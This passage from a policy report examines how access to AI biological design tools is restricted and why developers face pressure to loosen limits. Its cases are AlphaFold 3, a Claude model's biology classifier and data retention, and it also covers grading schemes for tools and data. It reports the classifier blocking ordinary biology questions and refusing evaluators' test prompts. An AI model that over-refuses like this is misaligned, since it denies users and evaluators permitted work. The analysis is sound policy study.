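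Where a platform is based can also put people off. Some interviewees thought scientists abroad might find it difficult to take part in a platform run by the US government. One said some scientists may be reluctant to identify themselves at all, for fear that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. This is one person's remark, but the problem would be hard to detect even if it were common, because scientists who are afraid to apply never appear among the rejected applicants.

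Carter and Butchello list no contributors from organisations based in Africa, Asia or Latin America, so their evidence about the Global South is largely second-hand. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, makes a more direct complaint. Its author argues that scientists in countries such as Brazil already have less access to computing, software and laboratory supplies. AI tools could narrow that gap, but only if ordinary academics outside the major research centres can use them. A single post can't show how many people are in this position, but OpenAI's plan for individual academic laboratories covers only US universities, which gives the complaint some weight.

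Neither source estimates how many legitimate researchers have been turned away or never applied. A developer could show whether the pattern is real by publishing the number of applications and approvals by country and type of institution.

### The case against restricting most tools

Many protein designers think restrictions target the wrong stage. At a workshop in January 2025, several argued that a design on a computer is not itself a hazard, because someone has to make the molecule first, and finding a design that works usually takes extensive laboratory testing. In their view, strict controls are certain to hinder open, collaborative science, while the risks they protect against are small and poorly defined.

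Rivera agrees with much of this. Biosecurity experts have not settled which misuse scenarios developers should guard against, and the academic groups that build most of the tools can rarely pay to host them. He also doubts that these groups are equipped to judge which applicants to trust. He concludes that managing access to current tools would probably be "more of an impediment to legitimate science" than a gain for security. But he expects riskier tools before long and supports tiered access for them. He accepts that a design cannot directly cause harm until someone makes the molecule, but he thinks earlier safeguards are worth considering because better tools may soon reduce the testing needed and catching a threat at the design stage is more effective.

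Carter and Butchello reply that the burden can be small. Their framework requires no checks for the lowest-risk tools, so they and the critics disagree mainly about the tools above that level. For the next level up, they propose confirming an email address and an institutional affiliation. Many of their interviewees thought this would reduce risk without adding a significant burden, since biologists already register in much the same way to use some databases and to buy materials. A scientist who plans to build a design based on a dangerous pathogen already faces tougher checks from DNA suppliers, which often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask for less than this even for the highest-risk tools.

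This reply is persuasive for a university virologist who makes one request, but weaker for a computational biologist who never orders DNA and so has no existing approvals to reuse. It also rests on interviewees' expectations, because nobody seems to have timed the process or counted how many applicants give up. Checking an email address burdens applicants much less than reviewing a project plan. The burden also grows with the number of tools, since a researcher who compares a dozen might have to apply to a dozen developers.

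A shared approval would deal with the repetition. Rivera describes a "passport" model that the US National Institutes of Health uses for sensitive health data, in which researchers pass training and screening once and then only have to describe each new project. Their institution must also take contractual responsibility for what they do. Most university scientists would then make one request instead of many, but independent researchers would still have no institution to accept that responsibility.

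## Why developers come under pressure to loosen restrictions

A biologist who keeps meeting refusals can complain, switch to another tool or stop citing the developer's work, each of which hurts the developer. Adoption pressure is the resulting incentive to relax restrictions to gain or keep users, citations, revenue or publication. Google DeepMind widened access to AlphaFold 3 in 2024 after scientists protested, and Anthropic narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology filter in 2026 after users protested. DeepMind's restrictions were largely commercial, and Anthropic's filter was broader than the company wanted, so neither is a clear case of a developer giving up security to gain popularity.

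### How Google DeepMind opened AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company built on DeepMind's research, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, but outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which had a daily cap on predictions (later doubled to 20) and a fixed list of molecules. They could not use it commercially. Meanwhile, Isomorphic was using the model on its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical partners, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News.

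Structural biologists were emailing one another in protest within an hour. *Nature* had accepted pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, in place of the code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's peer reviewers, had warned the editors that publishing without the code would be a mistake, and they did not send him the revised version. He and others submitted an open letter on 14 May. The letter, quoted at length in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. More than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of the month.

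DeepMind gave way within days of publication. Its vice president of research, Pushmeet Kohli, and Isomorphic's chief AI officer, Max Jaderberg, said they were working on releasing the model, including its weights, to academics within six months. DeepMind published the code on 11 November and offered the weights on request to researchers at non-commercial organisations.

By then AlphaFold 3 had competition. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University had begun rebuilding the model from its pseudocode in May. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September. Later in November, MIT researchers released Boltz-1, whose weights companies may use as well as academics.

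The order of events fits adoption pressure well. DeepMind wanted publication in *Nature* and the respect of structural biologists, and both depended on people who objected to its terms. But Kohli explained the limits mostly in business terms. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes him as wanting scientists to have access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks. DeepMind was therefore not abandoning a safeguard it thought the public needed.

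*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, mentioned biosecurity as one of the factors the journal considers when authors want to withhold code. A cap on daily predictions looks the same whether or not biosecurity is the reason for it, so anyone reviewing such a limit would have to ask the developer for its reasons and some evidence of them.

DeepMind also gave the critics only part of what they wanted. Academics got the weights, but drug companies, Isomorphic's potential rivals, still cannot use them. The case shows that scientists can persuade a developer to loosen a restriction when the developer loses little by doing so. It is poor evidence of what DeepMind would have done if its experts had found a serious biosecurity risk.

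### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with automated filters, or classifiers, that send sensitive requests to a weaker model. At first, the filters sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Anthropic said it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons-related questions was enough. In one of its tests, Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a gene-therapy virus's shell, without task-specific training.

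Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards were stricter than it would like and that it hoped to narrow them soon. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later said that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while refining them. In this case, the pressure to release led at first to an overly broad restriction, because Anthropic wanted to offer the model to people in other fields before it had a precise filter for biology.

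The company reported that its safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average doesn't show the burden on biologists, who made up a small share of users and met the filter constantly. In June, Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, accused the company of making strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence of biological competence. The biologist also feared that governments would believe the company and impose similar filters on everyone. Independent evaluators had a different complaint. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several organisations could not fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

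Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for part of June because of a US government order. When it came back in July, some users who posted screenshots of it refusing schoolbook questions threatened to cancel their subscriptions, NDTV Profit reported. A biologist who stops using Claude at home might also cost Anthropic a contract with her employer. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic told investors that people who like using Claude on their own become advocates for it at work and "seed adoption" across their organisations.

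On 7 August Anthropic announced a new version of the filter. The company had rewritten the rules for which biology requests to block, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology blocks fell by 85%. Fable 5 would now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it would give clinicians more support. It still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design.

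### Erosion or better calibration?

Constantin reported the change as a loosening, and Anthropic called it an improvement. Both could be correct, because a developer can make a filter block fewer harmless requests in two ways. It can set the filter to block less of everything, which also lets more harmful requests through, or it can make the filter better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which can reduce both kinds of error.

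Anthropic says its retrained classifier is better at recognising subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions. It also says it moved the boundary for blocking into what it calls a safety margin, the requests it had blocked as a precaution even though they were very likely harmless.

The 85% figure doesn't measure how much each change contributed or how many dangerous requests the new filter misses. Suppose the old filter diverted 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 1,500. Diversions fall by 85% whether the new filter catches all ten dangerous requests or none. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no rate for missed requests and mentioned no outside audit of the change.

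Anthropic also described the 85% figure in two different ways. In August, the figure referred to all biology-related diversions. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different measures, though the two numbers would be close if nearly all the diverted requests were harmless and elementary, which is plausible.

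A developer also decides what counts as a false positive. Anthropic said in the same September announcement that its new cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because customers could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities. That part of the fall came from a change in what the rules permit, which would reduce false positives even if the filter were no more accurate. The change may well be sensible, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

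On balance, the biology change looks more like calibration than a weakening of safeguards. Anthropic had promised it before most of the complaints arrived, and an explanation of metamorphosis or a blood test gives an attacker very little help. The company also kept life sciences research and development off limits when it released Fable 5.1 in September. The complaints probably affected how soon Anthropic acted and whom it helped first. In June it had said some biomedical researchers would get vetted access within weeks, but by September it had enrolled only the first participants, and only organisations in the United States could use the restricted model. Anthropic loosened restrictions sooner for the general public, whose questions were the easiest to allow.

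Someone outside Anthropic could settle the question by running the old and new filters on the same dangerous requests and comparing how many each missed. The company could commission such a test, but its August announcement gives no sign that it did.

### A safeguard that business customers disliked

Anthropic's retreat on data retention is a clearer example of adoption pressure, although it concerns misuse in general rather than biology. When it launched Fable 5, the company said it would keep business customers' prompts and responses for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Many of these customers were used to zero data retention, under which the developer keeps nothing.

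Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged its data retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers did object, and OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement developed with more than 100 customers. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), a business still keeps its records for 30 days, but in cloud storage that it controls. Software periodically scans the records for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic learns that there was an alert but cannot read the records. The first version came out on 23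 November. Until then, eligible customers could use the Fable models with no retention, which left them without either safeguard for almost three months.

The new system may work well against a thief who has stolen a customer's password, since the customer will want to know. It is weaker against a customer's employee, and weaker still against a customer whose managers would rather not investigate, because nobody outside the organisation can read the evidence. Biological misuse could happen in either of those two ways, and OpenAI likewise relies on the organisations it approves for GPT-Rosalind to supervise their own staff.

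### Costs and norms in academic laboratories

University laboratories, which build a large share of biological design tools, have less revenue to protect and less money to spend. Publishing a model's weights costs them almost nothing. Hosting the model means paying for computers for as long as anyone uses it, and grants, which usually last a few years, may run out first. Managed access also requires staff to check applicants, read usage records and respond to rejected applicants who object. Rivera's white paper found that academic groups can rarely afford hosting, though nobody seems to have published how much vetting would cost them.

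Professional norms also put pressure on developers to loosen restrictions. The signatories of the AlphaFold 3 letter objected to "several deviations from our community's standards", and AlQuraishi complained that *Nature* expects academics to provide their source code but excused an industrial laboratory. If he is right, a university group that withheld its code for safety reasons might find it harder to publish than DeepMind did.

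Openness also gives the original developer free work from other scientists, along with the citations. Dunbrack pointed out that after AlphaFold 2, other scientists built easier ways to use it, ran it on a large scale and adapted it to particular types of protein. AlQuraishi's group used its open-source version of AlphaFold 2 to study how the system performs on kinds of structure absent from its training data. Some of this work also helps people understand when a model fails, which is useful for safety.

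A laboratory that accepted all these disadvantages would still have little influence over other developers. Groups in dozens of countries build similar tools, and a funder or regulator in one country cannot make developers elsewhere restrict access.

### Competition and voluntary promises

Companies that sell general-purpose models face stronger competition. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by only about four months, so restricting a new ability may delay its spread by only a few months. Waiting also quickly costs the company money. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its prospectus came from models less than six months old, so a two-month delay would use up a good part of a model's best-selling period. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could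 slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

In February 2026, with competitors in mind, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' safeguards were inadequate. It made the change in a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

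An earlier change was less stark. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety standards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model with third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024, and that the current version did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. The policy still lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised.

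More recently, the commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. All of this concerns AI development in general, so it is only indirect evidence about access to biological tools. It does show that a company with an unusually strong public commitment to safety has revised its promises. The companies and laboratories that set access rules for biological models are equally free to revise theirs.

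### A simple model of the developer's choice

A short calculation shows how these pressures combine. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a developer considers only its own finances. It will restrict access if

*s* × *H* > *L* + *C*

where *H* is the expected harm that the restriction would prevent, *s* is the share of that harm the developer would otherwise have borne, *L* is the value of the users it would lose, and *C* is the cost of checking users.

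Suppose the tool has 10,000 users, each worth $500 to the developer, and 20% of them would leave if access were restricted. *L* is then $1 million, and checks cost another $300,000. The restriction would prevent $10 million of expected harm, of which the developer would have borne 1%. Restricting access would therefore save the developer $100,000 and cost it $1.3 million, so it leaves the tool open. If the departing users would also lose about $1 million, the restriction would cost $2.3 million in all, so society gives up a net benefit of $7.7 million.

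A developer can easily bear as little as 1% of the expected harm when the harm is rare and enormous. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster is an expected harm of $10 million. A developer worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is at most $100,000, or 1% of the total.

If a rival then openly releases an equivalent tool, and 90% of the people who would have misused the first one could use the rival's instead, the restriction prevents only $1 million of harm and the developer's gain falls to $10,000. More of its legitimate users may also leave, because they now have an alternative. If all 2,000 switch to the rival and lose nothing, the restriction still benefits society, because its only cost is the checks, but if they abandon their projects, it costs more than it saves.

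| Change to the example | Developer's gain | Developer's cost | Does it restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $1.3 million | No |
| A rival releases an equivalent tool | $10,000 | At least $1.3 million | No |
| Liability raises the developer's share of the harm to 15% | $1.5 million | $1.3 million | Yes |
| A subsidy pays for the checks | $100,000 | $1 million | No |
| A better filter cuts lost users from 20% to 3% | $100,000 | $450,000 | No |
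| A common rule for all developers cuts lost users to 5% | $100,000 | $550,000 | Only if someone enforces the rule |

Liability changes *s*, the share of the harm that the developer bears. In this example, restricting access would pay off only if that share reached 13%. But a court cannot collect more than a developer has, so even full liability for the $100 billion disaster would leave the share at 1%. A law that also required insurance could raise it, because the insurer would have more to lose and would want to see the developer's safeguards.

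A subsidy reduces *C*, which helps a university more than a company. Suppose that each lost user costs an academic group only $20 in citations and goodwill, or $40,000 in all. Once someone else pays for the checks, its $100,000 share of the avoided harm is enough to justify restricting. (A group with few assets may bear much less than 1% of the harm, in which case the subsidy would not be enough.)

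A common rule affects both *L* and *H*. If every equivalent tool has the same checks, users have less reason to leave, and people who intend harm cannot switch to a tool without them. The rule still needs enforcement, because each developer would save money by ignoring it while the others complied. With a common rule and a subsidy for checks, the developer would have to bear only 2.5% of the harm for compliance to pay, so a modest penalty is more likely to work.

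The result depends heavily on *H*, which nobody can estimate well. Critics who think most current tools pose little danger can set *H* at $500,000 instead of $10 million. The developer would still leave its tool open, but that would now be the right decision for society too. The model therefore gives no reason to restrict the typical tool. It shows only that a developer's finances would lead it to the same decision at either value.

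### Why some restrictions last

On these assumptions, safeguards should be rare. Epoch AI found that about 3% of biological models had any, but safeguards would also be rare if most of the models were harmless, so the restrictions that have survived are more informative.

Several restrictions suit the developer's business. DeepMind still withholds AlphaFold 3's weights from companies, which protects Isomorphic, and EvolutionaryScale still keeps its larger ESM3 models on its own servers. Other restrictions take little work to maintain. The Arc Institute only had to exclude certain viruses from Evo 2's training data once, and it has no applicants to check.

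Anthropic's block on professional biology is harder to explain this way. Drug companies are valuable customers, and Anthropic says it is eager to serve them. In September it cut the cost of using Fable, relaxed its data-retention rule and narrowed its cybersecurity filter, and said all three changes were responses to customer feedback, but it did not lift the biology block. It appears to believe the risk is real, and it has since worked with the US government on vetted access, which would make a sudden reversal awkward. The block is the best evidence that a developer can resist pressure from its customers, although it had lasted only about three months when Fable 5.1 came out.

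The simple model omits financial reasons a developer may have to keep restrictions. In the example, a restriction would pay for itself if it brought in another $1.2 million, perhaps from one large corporate customer that wanted a supplier with a good safety record. Anthropic told investors that failures to manage safety could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also told them that people could sue it over harm its models caused, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These statements are weak evidence of how much these risks influence its decisions, since companies preparing to sell shares routinely list every risk they can think of.

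Developers also partly share a reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's model could damage the whole industry. Careful developers therefore have a reason to want rules for everyone, but careless ones have less reason to improve because their competitors would bear part of the damage.

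Some observers think restrictions are good publicity. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and notes that the company released Fable to the public only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. If a restriction advertises how powerful a model is, the publicity can offset some of the developer's losses from imposing it. But most of that benefit comes from the announcement, so the developer would have less reason to maintain the restriction once a newer model was attracting more press coverage.

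Corporate customers could push developers to tighten or loosen restrictions. A drug company may prefer a supplier that is unlikely to cause a scandal, but business customers objected to Anthropic's data-retention rule. Such customers can have considerable influence, since two clients reportedly account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. A university laboratory that gives its model away has no corporate customers or share price to worry about, so if it restricts access, it does so mainly out of conviction or because a funder, journal or government requires it.

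## Deciding which tools need restricted access

A funder or government that wants developers to restrict access must first say which tools to restrict. Outside reviewers also need a shared standard, because without one they can check only whether a developer followed its own policy, which the developer can rewrite under pressure. The main proposals grade tools by their capabilities, their training data, or the computing power used to train them.

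### Computing power

The first US attempt to set a threshold used computing power. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data and above 10²⁶ for others.

Computing power is easy to measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and checking the figure doesn't require an understanding of virology. For language models, computing power is also a reasonable guide to their ability, because models trained with more have generally performed better.

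A compute threshold works much less well for biology. Rivera compares two well-known tools. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train, just over the order's threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. Yet Rivera thinks that designing proteins could create greater hazards than predicting their structures, so the order would have covered AlphaFold 3 but missed the more worrying tool.

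Two tools are too few to show that computing power never matters, but Rivera also cites ProteinGym, a set of public tests of how well models predict the effects of mutations. GEMME, which uses only a handful of simple parameters, ranked tenth of 72 models on these tests, ahead of some much larger protein models.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. To cover RFdiffusion, it would have to fall to a level that university groups can easily afford, and officials would receive reports on many harmless models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that it is harder to get so many scattered developers to comply.

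The order only required reports, so a harmless model above the threshold meant only some extra paperwork for its developer. A similar rule could still help officials learn about very large biological models without burdening developers much. It would be a poor basis for restricting access, where restricting a harmless model or failing to restrict a dangerous one would do much more harm.

### How the Global Risk Index scores a tool

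The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe based their Global Risk Index on what tools can do and how easily people can get them. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method. The analysts defined eight categories of tool:

- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogen properties
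- prediction of how pathogens interact with their hosts
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* studied 57 tools closely. It rated each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning abilities that would help someone cause harm, and its maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into a single score. Thirteen tools fell into the highest category, Red. Another 15 were Amber, which means they should be assessed case by case, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

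The combined score helps a government decide which tools to look at first. It is less useful for an access decision because it includes availability, which is what the developer has to decide. If a tool is Red partly because anyone can download it, moving it to a hosted service could lower its score without changing what it can do. A developer planning a release needs a separate capability rating, or a score for each way of releasing the tool.

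RAND is building a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and the developer's deployment choices, then point the developer to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. The estimate will also depend on honest answers from developers, who may want a low score.

Assessors can rate a tool by reading about it or by testing it. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue for assessments based on published research and consultation with experts and others involved. This is a practical way to cover dozens of tools, and assessors don't have to attempt dangerous designs. But a scientific paper usually describes what the developers built a tool to do, so assessors may miss further uses that other people find for it.

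The Index does not name the 57 tools it scored. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid guiding people towards the most dangerous ones. That is a good reason, but without the names, other scientists cannot check the ratings, and a developer cannot look up its own tool's rating to dispute it. RAND plans to publish summaries from the Index's successor and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments. Officials could then question a developer about a high score. A score that led to restrictions would be hard to defend unless at least the developer could see the reasons for it.

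### NTI's four risk levels

In their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello connect a tool's risk more directly to access. They adapt the Index's misuse scenarios for the same eight categories and ask developers to place each tool at one of four levels.

| Risk level | Carter and Butchello's example |
|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |
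| 2, low | A general model trained on diverse protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory tests of its results |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns adeno-associated virus to evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work on other viruses |
| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on how variants behave |

Three factors can raise a tool's level:

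- **New experimental data.** Public data on pathogens are limited, so a model trained or tested on fresh measurements may have abilities that other models lack.
- **Novel designs.** The concern is greater if a model can produce working molecules very different from those in nature, and greater still if laboratory tests have confirmed that they work.
- **Generality.** A model that works across many organisms could be misused in more ways.

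The factors do not add up to a score. The level 2 example is very general and the level 3 example is narrow, but the narrow model ranks higher because its one ability is closer to something an attacker might want. Sensible assessors could disagree about how to weigh such differences.

Even so, the levels classify Rivera's two tools better. AlphaFold 3 closely resembles the level 1 example, while RFdiffusion has at least one aggravating factor because it produces novel designs. Ranking the two by computing power would give the opposite order.

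Evo 2 is harder to classify. At its release in early 2025, it broadly resembled the level 2 example. Researchers later used Evo models to design working bacteriophage genomes, which could justify a higher level by Carter and Butchello's criteria. The published weights had not changed, but people had learned more about what they could do with them. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to allow for what others may later discover.

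The boundary between levels 1 and 2 probably matters to more developers than the one between levels 3 and 4. Carter and Butchello would allow fully open release only at level 1, and above that they would require stricter user checks as the risk rises. Large general models of proteins and genomes, which developers now often publish openly, could fall at level 2 or higher.

Most developers would be assessing their own tools. Carter and Butchello say that a full assessment requires expert knowledge of weapons development and likely attackers, which many developers lack. They also acknowledge that nobody has established best practice for assigning levels, and that even well-resourced laboratories have so far assessed their tools ad hoc.

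Academic developers have a reason to choose the lower level when in doubt. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author sits on university promotion committees, says that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would not see a managed release as a comparable contribution. A laboratory that puts its tool at level 1 can publish everything and get the credit, while at level 2 it must either check users or pay for hosting.

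Grading tools one at a time also misses what they can do together. Zakaria warns that fixed categories overlook risks that arise when people combine tools or connect them to an AI agent. For example, an interaction predictor can pick out a design model's most promising candidates, saving the user a lot of laboratory work. Restricting the predictor for that reason would make little sense, but assessors might need to raise the design model's level as predictors improve.

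### Grading the data instead

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed controls on the data used to train models. Computing power and code are widely available, but new data on pathogens take money and expertise to produce. The effect of leaving viral data out of ESM3 and Evo 2 suggests that a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data.

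A companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). These are separate from the biosafety levels used for laboratories.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
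| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect people | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants more dangerous than known natural strains, for families that could cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand, in a secure computing environment |

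In a secure environment of this kind, researchers run their code where the data is stored and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, although rarely to train large AI models.

The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already online. That limits the burden, but the rules would not stop anyone from training a model on the viral sequences that are public today. The rules would become more valuable if laboratories produced new datasets much more informative than the old ones.

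If data controls worked, they could reduce the need to restrict the tools themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that open release would be less worrying if the data needed to retrain a model for harm were hard to get. A protein designer who never works with dangerous viruses might then keep using open tools without any checks.

A project's lead researcher would classify the data before collecting them, a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time, and the researcher could then appeal to an independent body. Scientists have no similar way to challenge tool grades, because NTI leaves grading largely to developers and the Index has no public ratings to contest.

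Appeals work best when the rules are clear. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy on dual-use research for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment, because different people will answer differently. But their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They want an expert board to replace it with objective criteria, such as virus family and amount of data, but those criteria do not exist yet.

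The levels also depend on the uncertain assumption that a model can't learn much about a virus's behaviour from sequences alone. For this reason, the strictest levels mostly cover functional data, which link a virus's genes to its behaviour. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness using only sequences. If larger models can do this for more traits, the most sensitive abilities could come from data at the lower levels.

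Outbreaks also complicate decisions about access. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, since fast sharing helps scientists develop tests and vaccines. Someone would have to decide quickly, though in the first weeks it may be unclear whether an outbreak is significant.

Rivera supports narrow, tiered controls on the most sensitive data, but he points out that wealthy laboratories can get around them by generating their own data. Small laboratories can't, so they would bear more of the burden. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls around the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where geneticists agreed on early safety rules for their field. Their endorsement shows wide support for the principle, but not necessarily for these five levels.

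### The objection that restrictions are premature

Rivera's white paper came out in September 2025, before the NTI levels and the data levels, but its main objection applies to any scheme that restricts current tools.

He starts from the principle that a restriction should be proportionate to the threat. To judge whether it is, officials need a threat model, which is an account of who might misuse a tool, what they would do with it and which obstacle it would remove for them. Specialists in language models broadly agree on which abilities to worry about. They can also measure how much a model helps by giving it to some people and not others, then comparing the results.

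Specialists in design tools have no comparable agreement and few comparable tests. A common test measures how closely a model's ranking of protein variants matches the laboratory ranking. A high score shows that the model is good at biology, but gives little indication of whether someone could do more harm with it than without it. Rivera argues that until that changes, nobody can say with confidence which tools to restrict, who should run the checks or who should pass them.

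The burden on researchers is much clearer, so Rivera expects restrictions on today's tools to impede science more than they improve security. But he wants government agencies and outside experts to agree on threat models first, then set capability thresholds and develop tests for them, rather than leave the decision to developers. The government could require companies to submit models that might have dangerous abilities for testing before release, and could require similar reviews of federally funded projects. These requirements would give outsiders more power than NTI's framework does, because that framework relies on developers and platforms to adopt it.

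*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) supports his assessment of the evidence. It found that studies were often speculative or weak in method, and that the literature did not suggest an immediate risk from the tools then available. The review is almost two years old, but some of its caution still holds. In August 2026, the lead author of a RAND plan for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks said that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, though abilities were advancing very quickly, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

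*Governance strategies for biological AI* (Lu and Lewis, 2025) argues that policy built around the risk of misuse is too reactive, and that governments should also actively promote the benefits of biological AI. NTI's levels, for example, grade only danger, so a model that could speed up vaccine development would get the same level as an equally risky model with little practical use.

### How good are the replies?

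Others have begun to fill the gap Rivera identified. The Index and NTI's framework set out misuse scenarios for each category of tool, so developers no longer have to start from nothing. But these scenarios do not show how likely an attacker would be to succeed or how much the tool would help. A separate RAND scoring method comes closer because, as Marshall and colleagues describe it, it includes both the attacker's capacity and the type of biological change involved.

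None of this is the validated standard Rivera wants. Chan and colleagues also sort biological AI into risk tiers, but describe their tiers as a heuristic for coordinating policy rather than a validated scoring system. Bloomfield and colleagues call their data levels hypotheses to test. Rivera's complaint about the evidence is therefore still largely correct a year later.

The stronger reply comes from Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped develop the data levels. She says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and she thinks it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes even without knowing when they might happen. This is a powerful argument about open weights, because thousands of people may have copied a tool before anyone proves it is dangerous. But on its own, the argument would justify restricting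 almost any tool. It also needs a way to pick out the few that matter, which Rivera says is missing.

A rough grade could still be enough to decide which tools to test before release. If the grade is too high, the developer loses some time, but users do not permanently lose access. The Index put fewer than a quarter of 57 advanced tools in its highest category, so the number needing close attention at any time may be manageable. Restrictions could then depend on the test results. This would answer much of Rivera's objection if somebody developed good tests and the developer had to wait for the results.

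### Turning warning signs into thresholds

The National Academies have suggested some abilities to watch for in AI models. Rivera highlights two: inferring what makes a pathogen harmful and reliably generating viral genomes that can replicate.

The bacteriophage experiment shows that the second warning sign needs more detail before it can serve as a threshold. Some of the designs replicated, but only in bacteria, and the researchers had started from a known phage. A usable threshold must specify which viruses count, how different a design must be from anything in nature, and how often designs must work to count as reliable. If nobody settles these points in advance, the developer and its critics will argue about them after the result is known.

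Rivera thinks the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) should bring developers and biosecurity experts together to set thresholds. He notes that CAISI has done related work on language models but may lack some biological expertise, so he suggests pairing it with a department such as Energy or Health. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, asked for public comments on the safety of chemical and biological models in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests leading AI models for biological and other weapons risks. Manlangit and colleagues consider it the most promising institution in either country but say it is unclear whether its tests will lead to binding rules.

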